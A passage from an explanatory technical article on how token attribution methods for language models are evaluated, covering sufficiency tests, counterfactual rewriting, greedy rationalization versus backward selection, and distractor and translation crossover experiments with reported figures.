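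Soft-NS (sufficiency) = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC (comprehensiveness) = D′ / D₀

Higher values are better for both, as long as the methods being compared keep the same amount of text. For example, suppose two invented methods rank four words of a film review in the same order.

| Word | Method A | Method B | Method A after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "utterly" | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
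| "half" | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "second" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of words kept | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Method B will probably get the better sufficiency score because it keeps 1.8 words on average, while Method A keeps 1.1. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Taking the square root of Method A's scores makes it keep 1.8 words on average. Its scores then match Method B's exactly, which is the right result because the two methods differed only in scale.

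The bias was large in practice. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132 and the gradient-based methods got less than 0.09, so by this measure random scores explained Llama better. After the correction, random scores came last on the same reviews.

The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the inputs natural. Huang and Chan's version still deletes whole tokens in each random draw, and they acknowledge that the resulting inputs may differ from any naturally occurring text. Some of their figures seem to reflect this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, random scores had an average Soft-NC of 1.89 with Llama. A value above 1 means that removing some of the input moved the predictions further than zeroing all of it. Broken input seems the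 more likely cause. A removal could also have this effect legitimately, by turning a "yes" into a "no" while a blank input left Llama undecided, but it's hard to see why random removals would do this so reliably.

Most methods also beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need a lot of context for these tasks, or that the methods may put the top words in the wrong order. Llama's predictions from smaller fragments may also be too erratic for the choice of words to matter much. Whatever the reason, the soft tests provide little evidence about short rationales, which are the ones that people can read.

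### Rewriting the marked words

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) avoid testing the model on fragments. They replace the words an attribution method marks as important with other words, so the model always receives a complete and fluent text. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. To test an explanation of a positive film review, they blank out the top 10 per cent of its tokens and have the editor fill the gaps to make the review negative. If the classifier still labels the review positive, they blank out 20 per cent, and so on up to 50. An attribution method does well if the editor has to change few tokens.

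They also measured how unnatural different replacements are. For each model, they took 200 original sentences and found the level of improbability that only 1 per cent exceeded. They counted any altered sentence above that level as out-of-distribution. The table gives the share of such sentences for two versions of Google's small Gemma model on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. One version had extra training on these reviews, and the other was a general instruction-following model. Each range covers three attribution methods.

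| What happens to the marked tokens | Gemma trained on the reviews | Instruction-following Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) | 0.7–1.3% | 1.4–1.7% |
| An editor rewrites them (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 0.7–2.0% | 6.4–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| A token for "unknown word" takes their place | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Gemma's attention to them is set to zero | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

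For the instruction-following Gemma, the usual ways of removing words often produce strange input, and rewriting mostly avoids this. The choice of removal method also affects which attribution methods rank best. Rankings agreed closely from one editor to another, but poorly across the other replacements.

The low figures for the specialised Gemma are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that specialised models cope better with damaged input, and the rankings for this model did agree across all replacements. But they also cite evidence that specialised training erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to recognise odd text. A model that can no longer recognise odd text would also produce low figures, whether or not its predictions were reliable.

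With the specialised Gemma and the smaller Pythia editor, a simple gradient method had to change an average of 33.5 per cent of the tokens in the short reviews to change the label, compared with 44.6 per cent when tokens were chosen at random. Integrated gradients required 45.7 per cent, no better than random. For the instruction-following version, the figures were 40.8 per cent for the best method and 44.8 per cent for random choice, and on news articles no method consistently beat random. These averages understate the differences somewhat, because a text that never changed label counts as 50 per cent.

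Rewriting has its own difficulty because an editor adds evidence as well as removing it. For example, the editor can make "a clear sense of purpose" negative by changing "purpose" to "boredom", even if the classifier had based its positive prediction on "clear". If the prediction flips, that shows that a negative word in that position can change it, but not that the classifier relied on "purpose". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a related risk, that the editor may learn to exploit the classifier's shortcuts. They tested only classification, where the editor has an obvious opposite label to aim for, whereas a translation model has thousands of alternatives to each word.

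Zhao and Shan use a simpler form of rewriting in their attribution method. They replace random tokens with suggestions from RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and raise the scores of the replaced tokens if the original prediction becomes less likely. With a small GPT-2, this took 244 rounds on average, compared with 4,041 when the replacements were random words. But RoBERTa often predicts the original word. Given "Paris, the capital of" and a blank, it will put "France" back, and "France" will seem unimportant even if the model being explained depended on it heavily.

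### Training a second model on the explanation

The remaining option is to train a different model to predict from the fragments. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) took the highest-ranked source word and the highest-ranked earlier word of the translation for each prediction. They then trained new networks to predict the original translator's choice from those two words alone. They rated an attribution method as better when the new networks' perplexity was lower.

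For comparison, the original translator also received the two words with everything else masked. These results are for a transformer that translates from German to English.

| Attribution method | Perplexity of the original translator on the two words | Perplexity of the best new network |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing one word at a time | 54.3 | 5.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 193.4 | 10.7 |
| Attention | 196.9 | 13.8 |
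| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 13,400 | 119.5 |

The gap between the columns indicates roughly how much the fragment problem can distort a test. Two words from the best method narrow the choice to the equivalent of 5.5 equally likely tokens, but the original translator can't use them and does about ten times worse. The new networks learn from the original translator's own predictions, including its mistakes. They come close to the sum over missing words described above without changing the model under study.

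The methods rank in the same order in both columns, so the broken inputs did not completely ruin the comparison, but they did make it unstable. When Li and colleagues drew new random test sets for Chinese to English, the original translator gave the same order in only 53 to 75 per cent of them, while the new networks did so in at least 97 per cent. On two of three larger datasets, attention ranked above the size of the gradient with the original translator and below it with the new networks. The best and worst methods kept their places throughout. A test with broken inputs may therefore still detect large differences between methods, even if it can't rank methods that perform similarly.

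But a new network can only show that the marked words are informative. Suppose a sentence mentions both Paris and France, and the original translator used only "France". A method that marks "Paris" could do just as well in this test, because a new network can learn to get the same answer from "Paris". The choice of which words to mark can also reveal the answer. If an attribution method happened to mark a comma whenever the translator was about to write "the", the new network would learn to predict "the" from the marked comma, and the comma would look like an excellent explanation.

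This second worry is especially serious for the experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who give a student model a full map of scores linking each source token to each token of the translation. They compute the map from the finished translation, and the student receives it even at test time, before it has written anything. With attention maps, the student's BLEU score from German to English rose from 25.8 to 45.8 on human translations, and from 54.6 to 75.4 when the goal was to reproduce the first model's translations. Random maps and simple diagonal ones lowered the score on human translations by 3 to 4 points, so the student was getting information from the attributions.

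The maps improved the student when the researchers put them into its encoder, which normally has access only to the source sentence. This suggests that the maps helped by supplying information about the translation. They rarely helped and often did harm in the cross-attention, the natural place for a map between source and translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map stops matching the text as soon as the student writes a different word. They describe the maps as a kind of memory from which the student can reconstruct the translation. A map can therefore provide a good hint about a translation without faithfully recording how the first model produced it.

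Poor results in these tests are easier to interpret than good ones. If a well-trained network can predict almost nothing from the marked words, the original translator is very unlikely to have based its choice on those words alone, though it may have combined them with unmarked words. If the network predicts the choice well, we still have to test whether the original translator used the same words, by changing them and running it again.

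## How is the smallest set of tokens that reproduces a prediction found?

A researcher can use the sufficiency test to build an explanation as well as to check one, by trying different sets of tokens and keeping the smallest set that passes. Vafa and colleagues define the best rationale this way. If y is the token that the model predicts from the full context, the best rationale S solves

minimize |S| subject to argmax p(y′ | S) = y

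Here |S| is the number of tokens in the rationale, and the condition means that y is still the most probable next token when the model has only those tokens. Several sets may tie for smallest, and any of them is acceptable.

A solution exists whenever y is the model's top prediction, because the full context then meets the condition. The full context fails the condition if somebody else wrote the text and the model would have continued it differently.

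### Why exact search is too slow

Each token is either in the rationale or out of it, so every extra token doubles the number of possible rationales. With 40 tokens to choose from, there are about 1.1 trillion.

Trying the smallest sets first and stopping at the first success helps only if the answer is very short. Suppose a prompt has 41 tokens and the last one is always in the rationale, as it must be for a transformer. Checking every rationale of up to six tokens then takes 760,099 runs of the model, and checking up to seven takes about 4.6 million. Vafa and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a manageable time as the context grows.

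Exact search becomes easy with far fewer candidates. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines a minimal context length as the length of the shortest run of tokens at the end of a text from which a model predicts the next word correctly and with a set margin of confidence. A text of 40 tokens has only 40 runs that end at its last token. But if the decisive word is near the beginning, the run has to include everything after it, so the result shows how much recent text the model needs, not which words in it matter.

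### Greedy rationalization

Vafa and colleagues approximate the smallest rationale by adding one token at a time, always the one that most raises the probability of the original prediction. In their example, the model predicts "bark" after "The loud and hungry dogs". The rationale starts with the last word, "dogs". The model then runs once with each of the other four words added to "dogs".

| Word added to "dogs" | Probability of "bark" |
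|---|---|
| "loud" | 0.41 |
| "hungry" | 0.13 |
| "The" | 0.04 |
| "and" | 0.03 |

"Loud" gives the highest probability, so the search adds it to the rationale. If "bark" is now the model's top prediction, the search stops with "loud dogs". If another word has a higher probability, such as "barking" with 0.45, the search continues by testing "The", "and" and "hungry", each together with "loud dogs". In the worst case, the rationale grows to include the whole context.

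The method needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients or attention weights. Finding a seven-token rationale among 40 candidate tokens takes about 225 runs, most of which take little compute because the model processes only a few tokens in each.

Vafa and colleagues also work out how the computation grows. Attention in a transformer takes computation proportional to the square of the number of tokens. In a context of t tokens, the search tries roughly t candidates at each step, so finding a rationale of m tokens takes on the order of m³t operations, while one ordinary prediction from the full context takes on the order of t². The two are equal when m is the cube root of t, so finding a rationale of 10 tokens in a context of 1,000 takes about as much computation as one ordinary prediction. This comparison covers only growth rates, and it leaves out the parts of a transformer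 whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

They also timed the search on a single graphics processor, using their 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Greedy rationalization took an average of 0.30 seconds per rationale, or 1.22 seconds when the model processed the full input with the unused tokens masked. Exhaustive search took more than 60 seconds, even though they timed it only on examples whose best rationale had six tokens or fewer.

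For translation, the search covers both the source sentence and the translation so far, and minimizes the total number of tokens chosen. When a model translates "The green witch arrived" and is about to write "bruja" after "Llegó la", the rationale starts with "la". The candidates are then "Llegó" and the four English words. If "witch" raises the probability of "bruja" the most and makes it the top prediction, the rationale is "witch" and "la". Source words and translated words count equally, so the rationale may contain no source words if the translation so far is enough to predict the next word.

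### Where greedy search goes wrong

The idea comes from a standard greedy method for the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that cover a list of items. The method repeatedly takes the set that covers the most remaining items, and mathematicians have proved a limit on how far its solution can be from the best one. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a set never covers more new items later than it would have earlier.

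A word's effect on a prediction depends on the other words in the context. In "Seven minus four equals", "seven" does little to make the prediction "three" more likely unless "four" is also present. Suppose the text is "On her third try, she wrote that seven minus four equals", with these invented probabilities.

| Words available besides "equals" | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|
| "seven" | 0.10 |
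| "four" | 0.12 |
| "third" | 0.15 |
| "third", "four" | 0.18 |
| "seven", "four" | 0.90 |
| "third", "seven", "four" | 0.91 |

The greedy search adds "third" first because it's the best single word for predicting "three". "Three" becomes the top prediction only after the search has also added both numbers. Because the search never removes a word, "third" stays in the rationale even though the two numbers alone are sufficient.

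Backward selection avoids this mistake by starting with the full text and removing words. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, used it on a network that predicts how highly a reviewer will rate a beer's aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for the smallest set of words that keeps a positive prediction at 0.85 or above. At each step they masked each remaining word in turn, then permanently masked the one whose removal left the predicted rating highest. Once every word was masked, they restored words in reverse order until the rating was back at 0.85.

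In the arithmetic example, backward selection would drop "third" early, since the probability of "three" barely changes without it. Carter and colleagues argue that their method handles such combinations better because it always tests a word together with all the other remaining words. They also prove that removing any single word from the result would break sufficiency. Greedy rationalization has no such guarantee, although a researcher could add one by trying to drop each token at the end. For a rationale of seven tokens, a first pass would take only six more runs.

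The search masks every word before putting some back because a prediction can fall below the threshold and then recover as more of the input disappears. In Carter and colleagues' example of a handwritten 9, stopping the first time the network's confidence fell below 0.7 would have left a much larger set of pixels than the one they eventually found.

Backward selection takes more computation. With 40 words it needs 820 runs, compared with about 225 for a greedy rationale of seven tokens. Many of the backward runs also use most of the text. The advantage is that backward selection makes its early decisions from nearly complete inputs. The greedy search makes its first choices from one or two isolated tokens, where an ordinary language model is least reliable, so it depends heavily on the compatibility training.

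Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest set, and a more elaborate search may not do better. Hase and colleagues found that only one of the search methods they tried reliably beat random search, and it beat the second-best method by at most 5.4 points of sufficiency. They did not test greedy rationalization.

### Turning a ranking into a sufficient rationale

Carter and colleagues compared backward selection with methods that only rank words by selecting words from each ranking in two ways. They either added words in rank order until the prediction was restored, or took the same number of top-ranked words as backward selection had needed, even if those words didn't restore the prediction.

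Among rationales that had to restore the prediction, those from the rankings were longer. The table gives the share of the review they contained for positive aroma predictions.

| Source of the ranking | Median share of the text | Longest rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

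In at least one review, integrated gradients ranked a necessary word so low that the rationale included almost the entire text. Its rationales often failed to preserve the prediction when limited to the length of those from backward selection. Vafa and colleagues did not compare methods at equal lengths, which affects how we should interpret their main experiment with GPT-2.

### The long-range agreement experiment

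This experiment uses prompts in which the model has to connect two words across an irrelevant sentence, called the distractor. One prompt begins "When my flight landed in Japan" and describes changing money and falling asleep. The distractor follows in brackets and describes a bad dream about the speaker's grandmother. The prompt ends with "I was staying in the capital," and GPT-2 should predict "Tokyo". The prediction depends on the earlier word "Japan", which is called the antecedent.

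Vafa and colleagues listed twelve such templates and filled them with word pairs from an existing collection of analogies. Some pairs are related by meaning, like "uncles" and "aunts", and others by grammar, like "tall" and "taller". They kept a pair only if each word was a single token and GPT-2 predicted the second word correctly both with and without the distractor. This left 175 examples.

For each method they recorded the average length of the rationales, how many contained the antecedent, and how many contained nothing from the distractor. They also searched exhaustively for the shortest possible rationale for each of 50 random examples. The search finished on the 40 where six tokens or fewer were enough. Attention rollout, one of the methods in the table, combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the last position. The table's last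 two columns come from a second run on the original GPT-2, without compatibility training.

| Method | Tokens in rationale | Length relative to the shortest possible | Antecedent included | Distractor avoided | Tokens, original GPT-2 | Distractor avoided, original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 | 100% | 43% | 13.1 | 30% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 100% | 2% | 19.5 | 2% |
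| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 99% | 13% | 20.1 | 3% |
| Size of the gradient | 22.5 | 4.1 | 100% | 6% | 24.8 | 8% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 99% | 0% | 34.9 | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 100% | 12% | 38.4 | 5% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 38.0 | 7.4 | 99% | 1% | 41.1 | 0% |

Greedy search finds rationales close to the shortest possible length. A ratio of 1.2 between the two lengths means, for example, that greedy search selects six tokens where five would have been enough. But the ratio covers only the 40 easier examples, and greedy search may do worse where the shortest rationale is long.

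The second run was a check on whether compatibility training had put the other methods at a disadvantage. It hadn't, since all of them needed more tokens without it. Greedy search gained the most from the training, which shortened its rationales from 13.1 tokens to 7.1. This makes sense because greedy search relies on the model's predictions from tiny fragments throughout, while the other methods rank tokens using the full text and use fragments only to decide where to stop.

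The methods hardly differ in the antecedent column. GPT-2 is unlikely to predict "Tokyo" without "Japan", and every method kept adding tokens until GPT-2 made the right prediction, so nearly every rationale was bound to include the antecedent. The methods differ more in the distractor column, where greedy search is at 43 per cent and no other method is above 13.

### Better or only shorter?

A rationale with few tokens has fewer chances to include something from the distractor. To see how much this matters, suppose that a share q of the context belongs to the distractor and that we pick m tokens at random. Then:

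expected number of distractor tokens = mq

probability of avoiding the distractor ≈ (1 − q)ᵐ

The second formula treats the picks as independent, but the true probability is slightly lower because each token picked from outside the distractor leaves fewer such tokens to pick. In the twelve templates, the bracketed sentence makes up an average of 38 per cent of the words before the predicted one, with a range of 28 to 47 per cent, so q is about 0.4. The last token is always in the rationale and never in the distractor, so a rationale of 7.1 tokens has 6.1 free picks.

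| Method | Free picks | Distractor tokens expected by chance | Probability of avoiding the distractor by chance | Share that avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4% | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 13.5 | 5.4 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 15.7 | 6.3 | 0.03% | 13% |
| Size of the gradient | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.002% | 6% |

All four methods seem to do much better than chance. But greedy search would also rank first, at 4 per cent, if each method's rationales were replaced with random ones of the same lengths, so its rank doesn't by itself show that it chooses tokens better.

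We can also run the formula backwards to find how often each free pick would have to land in the distractor to produce the observed share. The rate is 13 per cent for greedy search, 12 per cent for gradient size, 12 per cent for attention in the last layer, and 25 per cent for attention averaged over all layers. On this rough calculation, greedy search and gradients are about equally likely to pick a distractor token each time they add one. The difference between 43 and 6 per cent is about what we would expect when greedy search adds 6 tokens and gradients add 21.

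The calculation is rough mainly because it uses average lengths. If half of the greedy rationales had 3 tokens and half had 11.2, the average would still be 7.1, but random picks would avoid the distractor 18 per cent of the time instead of 4. A more uneven mix would raise the figure further. The lengths probably did vary a lot, since attention rollout's rationales averaged 36.9 tokens, yet 12 per cent of them avoided the distractor. The prompt about Japan has only about 23 tokens outside the brackets, so a rationale for it that avoids the distractor can't be longer than that. A proper baseline would draw a random set of tokens of the same length as each rationale.

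A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues also compared the lengths of rationales, using 107 passages from Lambada, a collection of stories in which the last word is hard to guess without the wider context. One person ranked the words by how much they would help, and another saw them one at a time until they guessed the last word. The words revealed by then formed the human rationale, which had six words on average. Greedy rationales had 17.9 tokens, and those from attention over all layers had 48.7. The greedy rationales also matched the human ones better, scoring 0.35 against 0.28 on F1, which penalizes both missing and extra words.

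But after only five tokens, attention agreed with people better than greedy search did. It lost this lead because it had to keep adding tokens until GPT-2 made the right prediction. Comparing complete rationales can therefore hide a good ranking. Agreement with people measures plausibility, though, so this result doesn't show which method is more faithful.

### The comparison at equal lengths

Zhao and Shan repeated the test with rationales of matched length. They ran greedy search on a smaller GPT-2 with 354 million parameters, counted the tokens in each greedy rationale, and took the same number from the top of every other method's ranking for that prompt. ReAGent is their own method, and Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate SHAP scores.

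They report separately what share of rationales include the antecedent and what share avoid the distractor, but these two figures limit the share that can do both. If 90 per cent include the antecedent and 75 per cent avoid the distractor, between 65 and 75 per cent do both. The last column gives these limits.

| Method | Antecedent included | Distractor avoided | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
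| Attention, last layer | 89.8% | 74.5% | 64.3–74.5% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% | 64.0–71.0% |
| Attention, all layers | 93.6% | 70.7% | 64.3–70.7% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% | 49.0–50.3% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0–47.1% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% | 28.7–35.7% |

Greedy search no longer has a clear lead. Four of the other seven methods avoided the distractor more often than greedy search did, and three of those four may have matched or beaten greedy search on both measures together. Integrated gradients never avoided the distractor in the original experiment but avoided it half the time in this one. The two experiments use different models and examples, so we can't attribute the whole change to length, but length is the most obvious reason.

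Greedy search still has the advantage that its rationales are sufficient, which this table doesn't measure. The other methods' rationales may not be sufficient, because they stop at lengths that, as Zhao and Shan acknowledge, favour greedy search. Carter and colleagues found that rationales cut to a fixed length were often insufficient. Together, the two experiments show that greedy search is much better at finding a small set of tokens that works, but they don't show that each token it picks is more relevant than the top choices of an attention ranking.

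Attention rollout shows why the test needs both measures. It avoided the distractor in 93 per cent of cases, more than any other method, but found the antecedent in only 36 per cent. In the prompt about Japan, a rationale containing only "I was staying in the capital" would avoid the distractor without explaining why GPT-2 chose Tokyo. A rationale containing the whole prompt would always include the antecedent but never avoid the distractor.

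Rollout may do well on the distractor only because of the distractor's position. In a model like GPT-2, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so as we trace attention back through more layers, more of it ends up at the start of the text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, with attention alone, this drift towards the first token grows with depth whatever the words are. Real transformers also carry each token's representation forward from layer to layer, which works against the drift. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that the two effects together often favour both ends of the text over the middle. The distractor is in the middle of every prompt, and the antecedent usually comes a few words after the start, so a method that favoured the two ends would often give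 both low scores.

Neither study tested these prompts, so this is only a possible explanation, but it fits another result from Herasimchyk and colleagues. Ordinary rollout gives a token's own representation and the attention to other tokens equal weight in every layer. When they estimated these weights for each layer, the gap between rollout and the measured influence of tokens at different positions shrank by about 85 per cent. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the more general objection that rollout traces how information moves inside a model and does not measure a token's effect on the prediction.

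### Later uses of the same prompts

Both experiments used versions of GPT-2, which are old and very small by current standards. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran the prompts on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but with different measures. Their method combines attention, the curvature of the model's output as the input changes, and the effect of masking each token. On Llama-3.1-70B it scored 9.9 for soft comprehensiveness, compared with 1.55 for the next best method, ReAGent. Soft scores don't measure how often an explanation includes the antecedent or the distractor, so we can't compare them with the GPT-2 results.

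Pramanik and colleagues also built a distractor test of 2,000 examples. Each example joins part of a story to a short science passage and a question about the science. In one, the story follows a protagonist returning to a village in winter, the passage is about photosynthesis, and the answer is "leaves". They add up the attribution scores on the important tokens in the science passage and subtract the scores on the story. This measure uses the scores directly, so it avoids the problem of rationales with different lengths.

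On Llama, their method got 5.10, ReAGent got 3.78, and attention rollout got −0.39. Under the definition, the scores for each paragraph add up to 1, so the difference should never exceed 1. The published figures must be on some other scale, so only their order is informative.

The fixed order of the two passages is a more serious problem. The story always comes first, so a method that favours later text would score well without finding the evidence, while one that favours earlier text would score badly, which may be why attention rollout did. Putting the story second in half of the examples would show how much of each score comes from position.

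## How does the translation test count distractor tokens, and what did it find?

A distractor test needs text that is known to be irrelevant. Vafa and colleagues wrote the distractors for their GPT-2 prompts by hand, but a researcher can make any number of them by joining unrelated texts. The researcher then knows which text each word came from, so nobody has to label the words that an explanation should mark.

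### Hybrid documents

The translation test follows an earlier test that Poerner and colleagues built for classifiers. Their networks classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative and sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. A network then classified each hybrid document, and each explanation method scored the words for the predicted class. The method got a hit if its highest-scoring word came from an original document of that class.

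In one example, a network assigned a hybrid post to the newsgroup on Middle East politics. One sentence in the post, about Armenians, came from that newsgroup. A gradient method gave its highest score to "denominational", which came from a post on another topic, so the method got no hit.

No method can get a hit if none of the ten sentences belongs to the predicted class, so Poerner and colleagues discarded such documents. This removed 14 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of the reviews. The table shows the share of hits for some of the methods on two kinds of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, which read a text word by word.

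| Method | Reviews, GRU | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 69% | 20% | 22% |
| Size of the gradient | 61% | 45% | 25% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 88% | 79% | 59% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 92% | 82% | 79% |
| LIMSSE | 94% | 85% | 83% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the predicted class's score back through the network, and at each step divides it among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text, runs the network on stretches of up to six words.

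A method with 61 per cent of hits on the hybrid reviews does worse than picking words at random, which gets 69 per cent. The random score is high because there are only two classes, so much of any hybrid review belongs to the predicted class. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the size of the gradient does badly because it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A complaint in a mostly positive hybrid could have a large effect on the prediction and so get a high score, even though it is evidence against the positive class.

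The test also assumes that the evidence for a label is in the fragments with that label. Poerner and colleagues claim this only on average, since a positive review can contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. They would therefore trust the test to compare methods but not to measure their absolute accuracy. An advantage over deletion is that every sentence stays grammatical, although the document as a whole makes no sense.

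That advantage is larger when missing words could themselves be evidence. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, point out that a detector might treat an omitted word as a sign of a human writer, so deleting words could change its verdict for the wrong reason. They joined random sentences from human and ChatGPT answers and ran the same test on three detectors. The hit rate was 69 per cent for SHAP, 55 per cent for LIME and 57 per cent for random scores. LIME's difference from random scores was not statistically significant. Anchor, which gives an if-then rule instead of scores, had a hit rate of 59 per cent, which was significantly better than random.

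### Joining two translations

Translation data show more exactly which tokens are irrelevant. A review's positive label describes only the review as a whole, but a translation made from one source sentence can't depend on a sentence that wasn't there.

Vafa and colleagues used their compatibility-trained German-English transformer, which has 40 million parameters, to translate 1,000 sentences from a test set. They joined the results at random into 500 pairs. If S₁ and S₂ are two German sentences and T₁ and T₂ are the model's English translations, the joined example has the source S₁S₂ and the translation T₁T₂. They then used each method to produce a rationale for every token of the joined translation.

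The model made T₁ from S₁ alone, so any token from S₂ in a rationale for a T₁ token counts as a crossover. In a rationale for a T₂ token, any token from S₁ or T₁ counts as one. A rationale for a T₁ token can't have crossovers on the target side, because the model writes from left to right and T₂ comes later.

This design partly avoids the problem of always putting the distractor in the same position. The irrelevant source sentence comes second for T₁ and first for T₂, so a method that favours the start of the source gains on one half of the test and loses on the other. In the target, however, the irrelevant text always comes first.

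For example, "Der Hund schläft" translates to "The dog sleeps", and "Wir trinken Tee" translates to "We drink tea". The joined source is "Der Hund schläft Wir trinken Tee" and the joined translation is "The dog sleeps We drink tea". We leave out the start and end markers, which belong to neither sentence. Suppose a method gives these invented rationales.

| Token explained | Source tokens in the rationale | Target tokens in the rationale | Source crossovers | Target crossovers |
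|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | "Der" | none | 0 | impossible |
| "dog" | "Hund" | "The" | 0 | impossible |
| "sleeps" | "schläft", "Tee" | "dog" | 1 | impossible |
| "We" | "Wir" | "sleeps" | 0 | 1 |
| "drink" | "trinken" | "We" | 0 | 0 |
| "tea" | "Der", "Hund", "schläft", "Tee" | "The", "drink" | 3 | 1 |

The six rationales have four source crossovers in total, so the mean is 4/6, or 0.67. Two of the six contain at least one, so the crossover rate is 2/6, or 0.33. Two rationales have one target crossover each, so the target mean and rate are both 0.33. If we counted only the three rationales that could have a target crossover, both target figures would double.

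Greedy search always includes the last available token. For the first word of T₂, "We", that token belongs to T₁, so every joined pair adds one automatic target crossover unless the count exempts it. If each translation has 20 tokens, this would affect one rationale in 40, or 2.5 per cent.

### The results

The means and rates in the table are from the results that accompany the published code, *sequential rationales* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021). The last two columns, added here, divide each mean by its rate to give the average number of crossovers in rationales that contain at least one.

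| Method | Mean, source | Mean, target | Rate, source | Rate, target | Per crossing rationale, source | Per crossing rationale, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 7 | 7 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 7 | 7 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 2.41 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 7 | 10 |
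| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 9 | 12 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 6.25 | 5.57 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 15 | 14 |

Greedy search has the lowest mean number of distractor tokens on both sides, but on the source side, a smaller share of the rationales based on gradient size contain any. In 100 rationales, greedy search would produce about nine that contain tokens from the wrong German sentence, usually just one. The gradient would produce only six, but these would contain about seven wrong tokens each. The gradient is therefore better on the source side for reducing how often a rationale includes any irrelevant text, while greedy search is better for reducing the total amount.

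The published figures have only two decimals, so the divisions are approximate. For greedy search on the source side, the unrounded mean could be from 0.115 to 0.125 and the rate from 0.085 to 0.095, which puts the result between 1.2 and 1.5. For the gradient, the result is between 6.1 and 7.4. Rounding therefore can't explain the difference between the two results.

This is probably because the two methods build rationales differently. Greedy search may pick a token from the wrong sentence at an early step, when the model has very little context, and then complete the rationale with tokens from the right one. A rationale built from a gradient ranking also includes every token from the wrong sentence that ranks above the last token the model needs.

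On the target side, greedy search crosses over in only 2 per cent of rationales, but those contain about six wrong tokens each (between 4.6 and 8.3, allowing for rounding), which is similar to the other methods. The automatic crossovers described above could account for many of these cases, but they add only one token each, so most of the mean must come from a few rationales that contain many wrong tokens.

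Last-layer attention has a source rate of 0.09, about as good as greedy search, but its target rate is 0.24. If the rates cover all rationales, including those for T₁, nearly half of its rationales for T₂ contain at least one token from T₁. Counting distractors only in the source would not have revealed this.

The size of the gradient is among the best methods here, although it did worse than chance on the hybrid reviews. A difference between the tasks may explain this. In a review, a sentence of the opposite class is evidence against the prediction, and measuring importance by the gradient's size treats that evidence as important. An unrelated German sentence is usually not evidence against an English word, so this problem arises less often in translation.

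### Crossovers expected by chance

As with the GPT-2 prompts, short rationales have fewer chances to include a distractor token. Calculating a rough baseline requires knowing how long the rationales are and what share of the context is irrelevant.

Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, and take a token halfway through a translated sentence. If the token is in T₁, its context consists of 40 source tokens and 10 earlier target tokens, and 20 of these 50 are in S₂. If it is in T₂, the context also includes the 20 tokens of T₁, so 20 of the 70 are in S₁. A context token picked at random is therefore in the wrong source sentence 40 per cent of the time for T₁ and 29 per cent for T₂, or 34 per cent on average.

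We can take the rationale lengths from another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which applied the methods to the same model to explain human translations of single sentences. One token in each rationale is fixed, so a method chooses 3.9 of the tokens in a rationale of 4.9.

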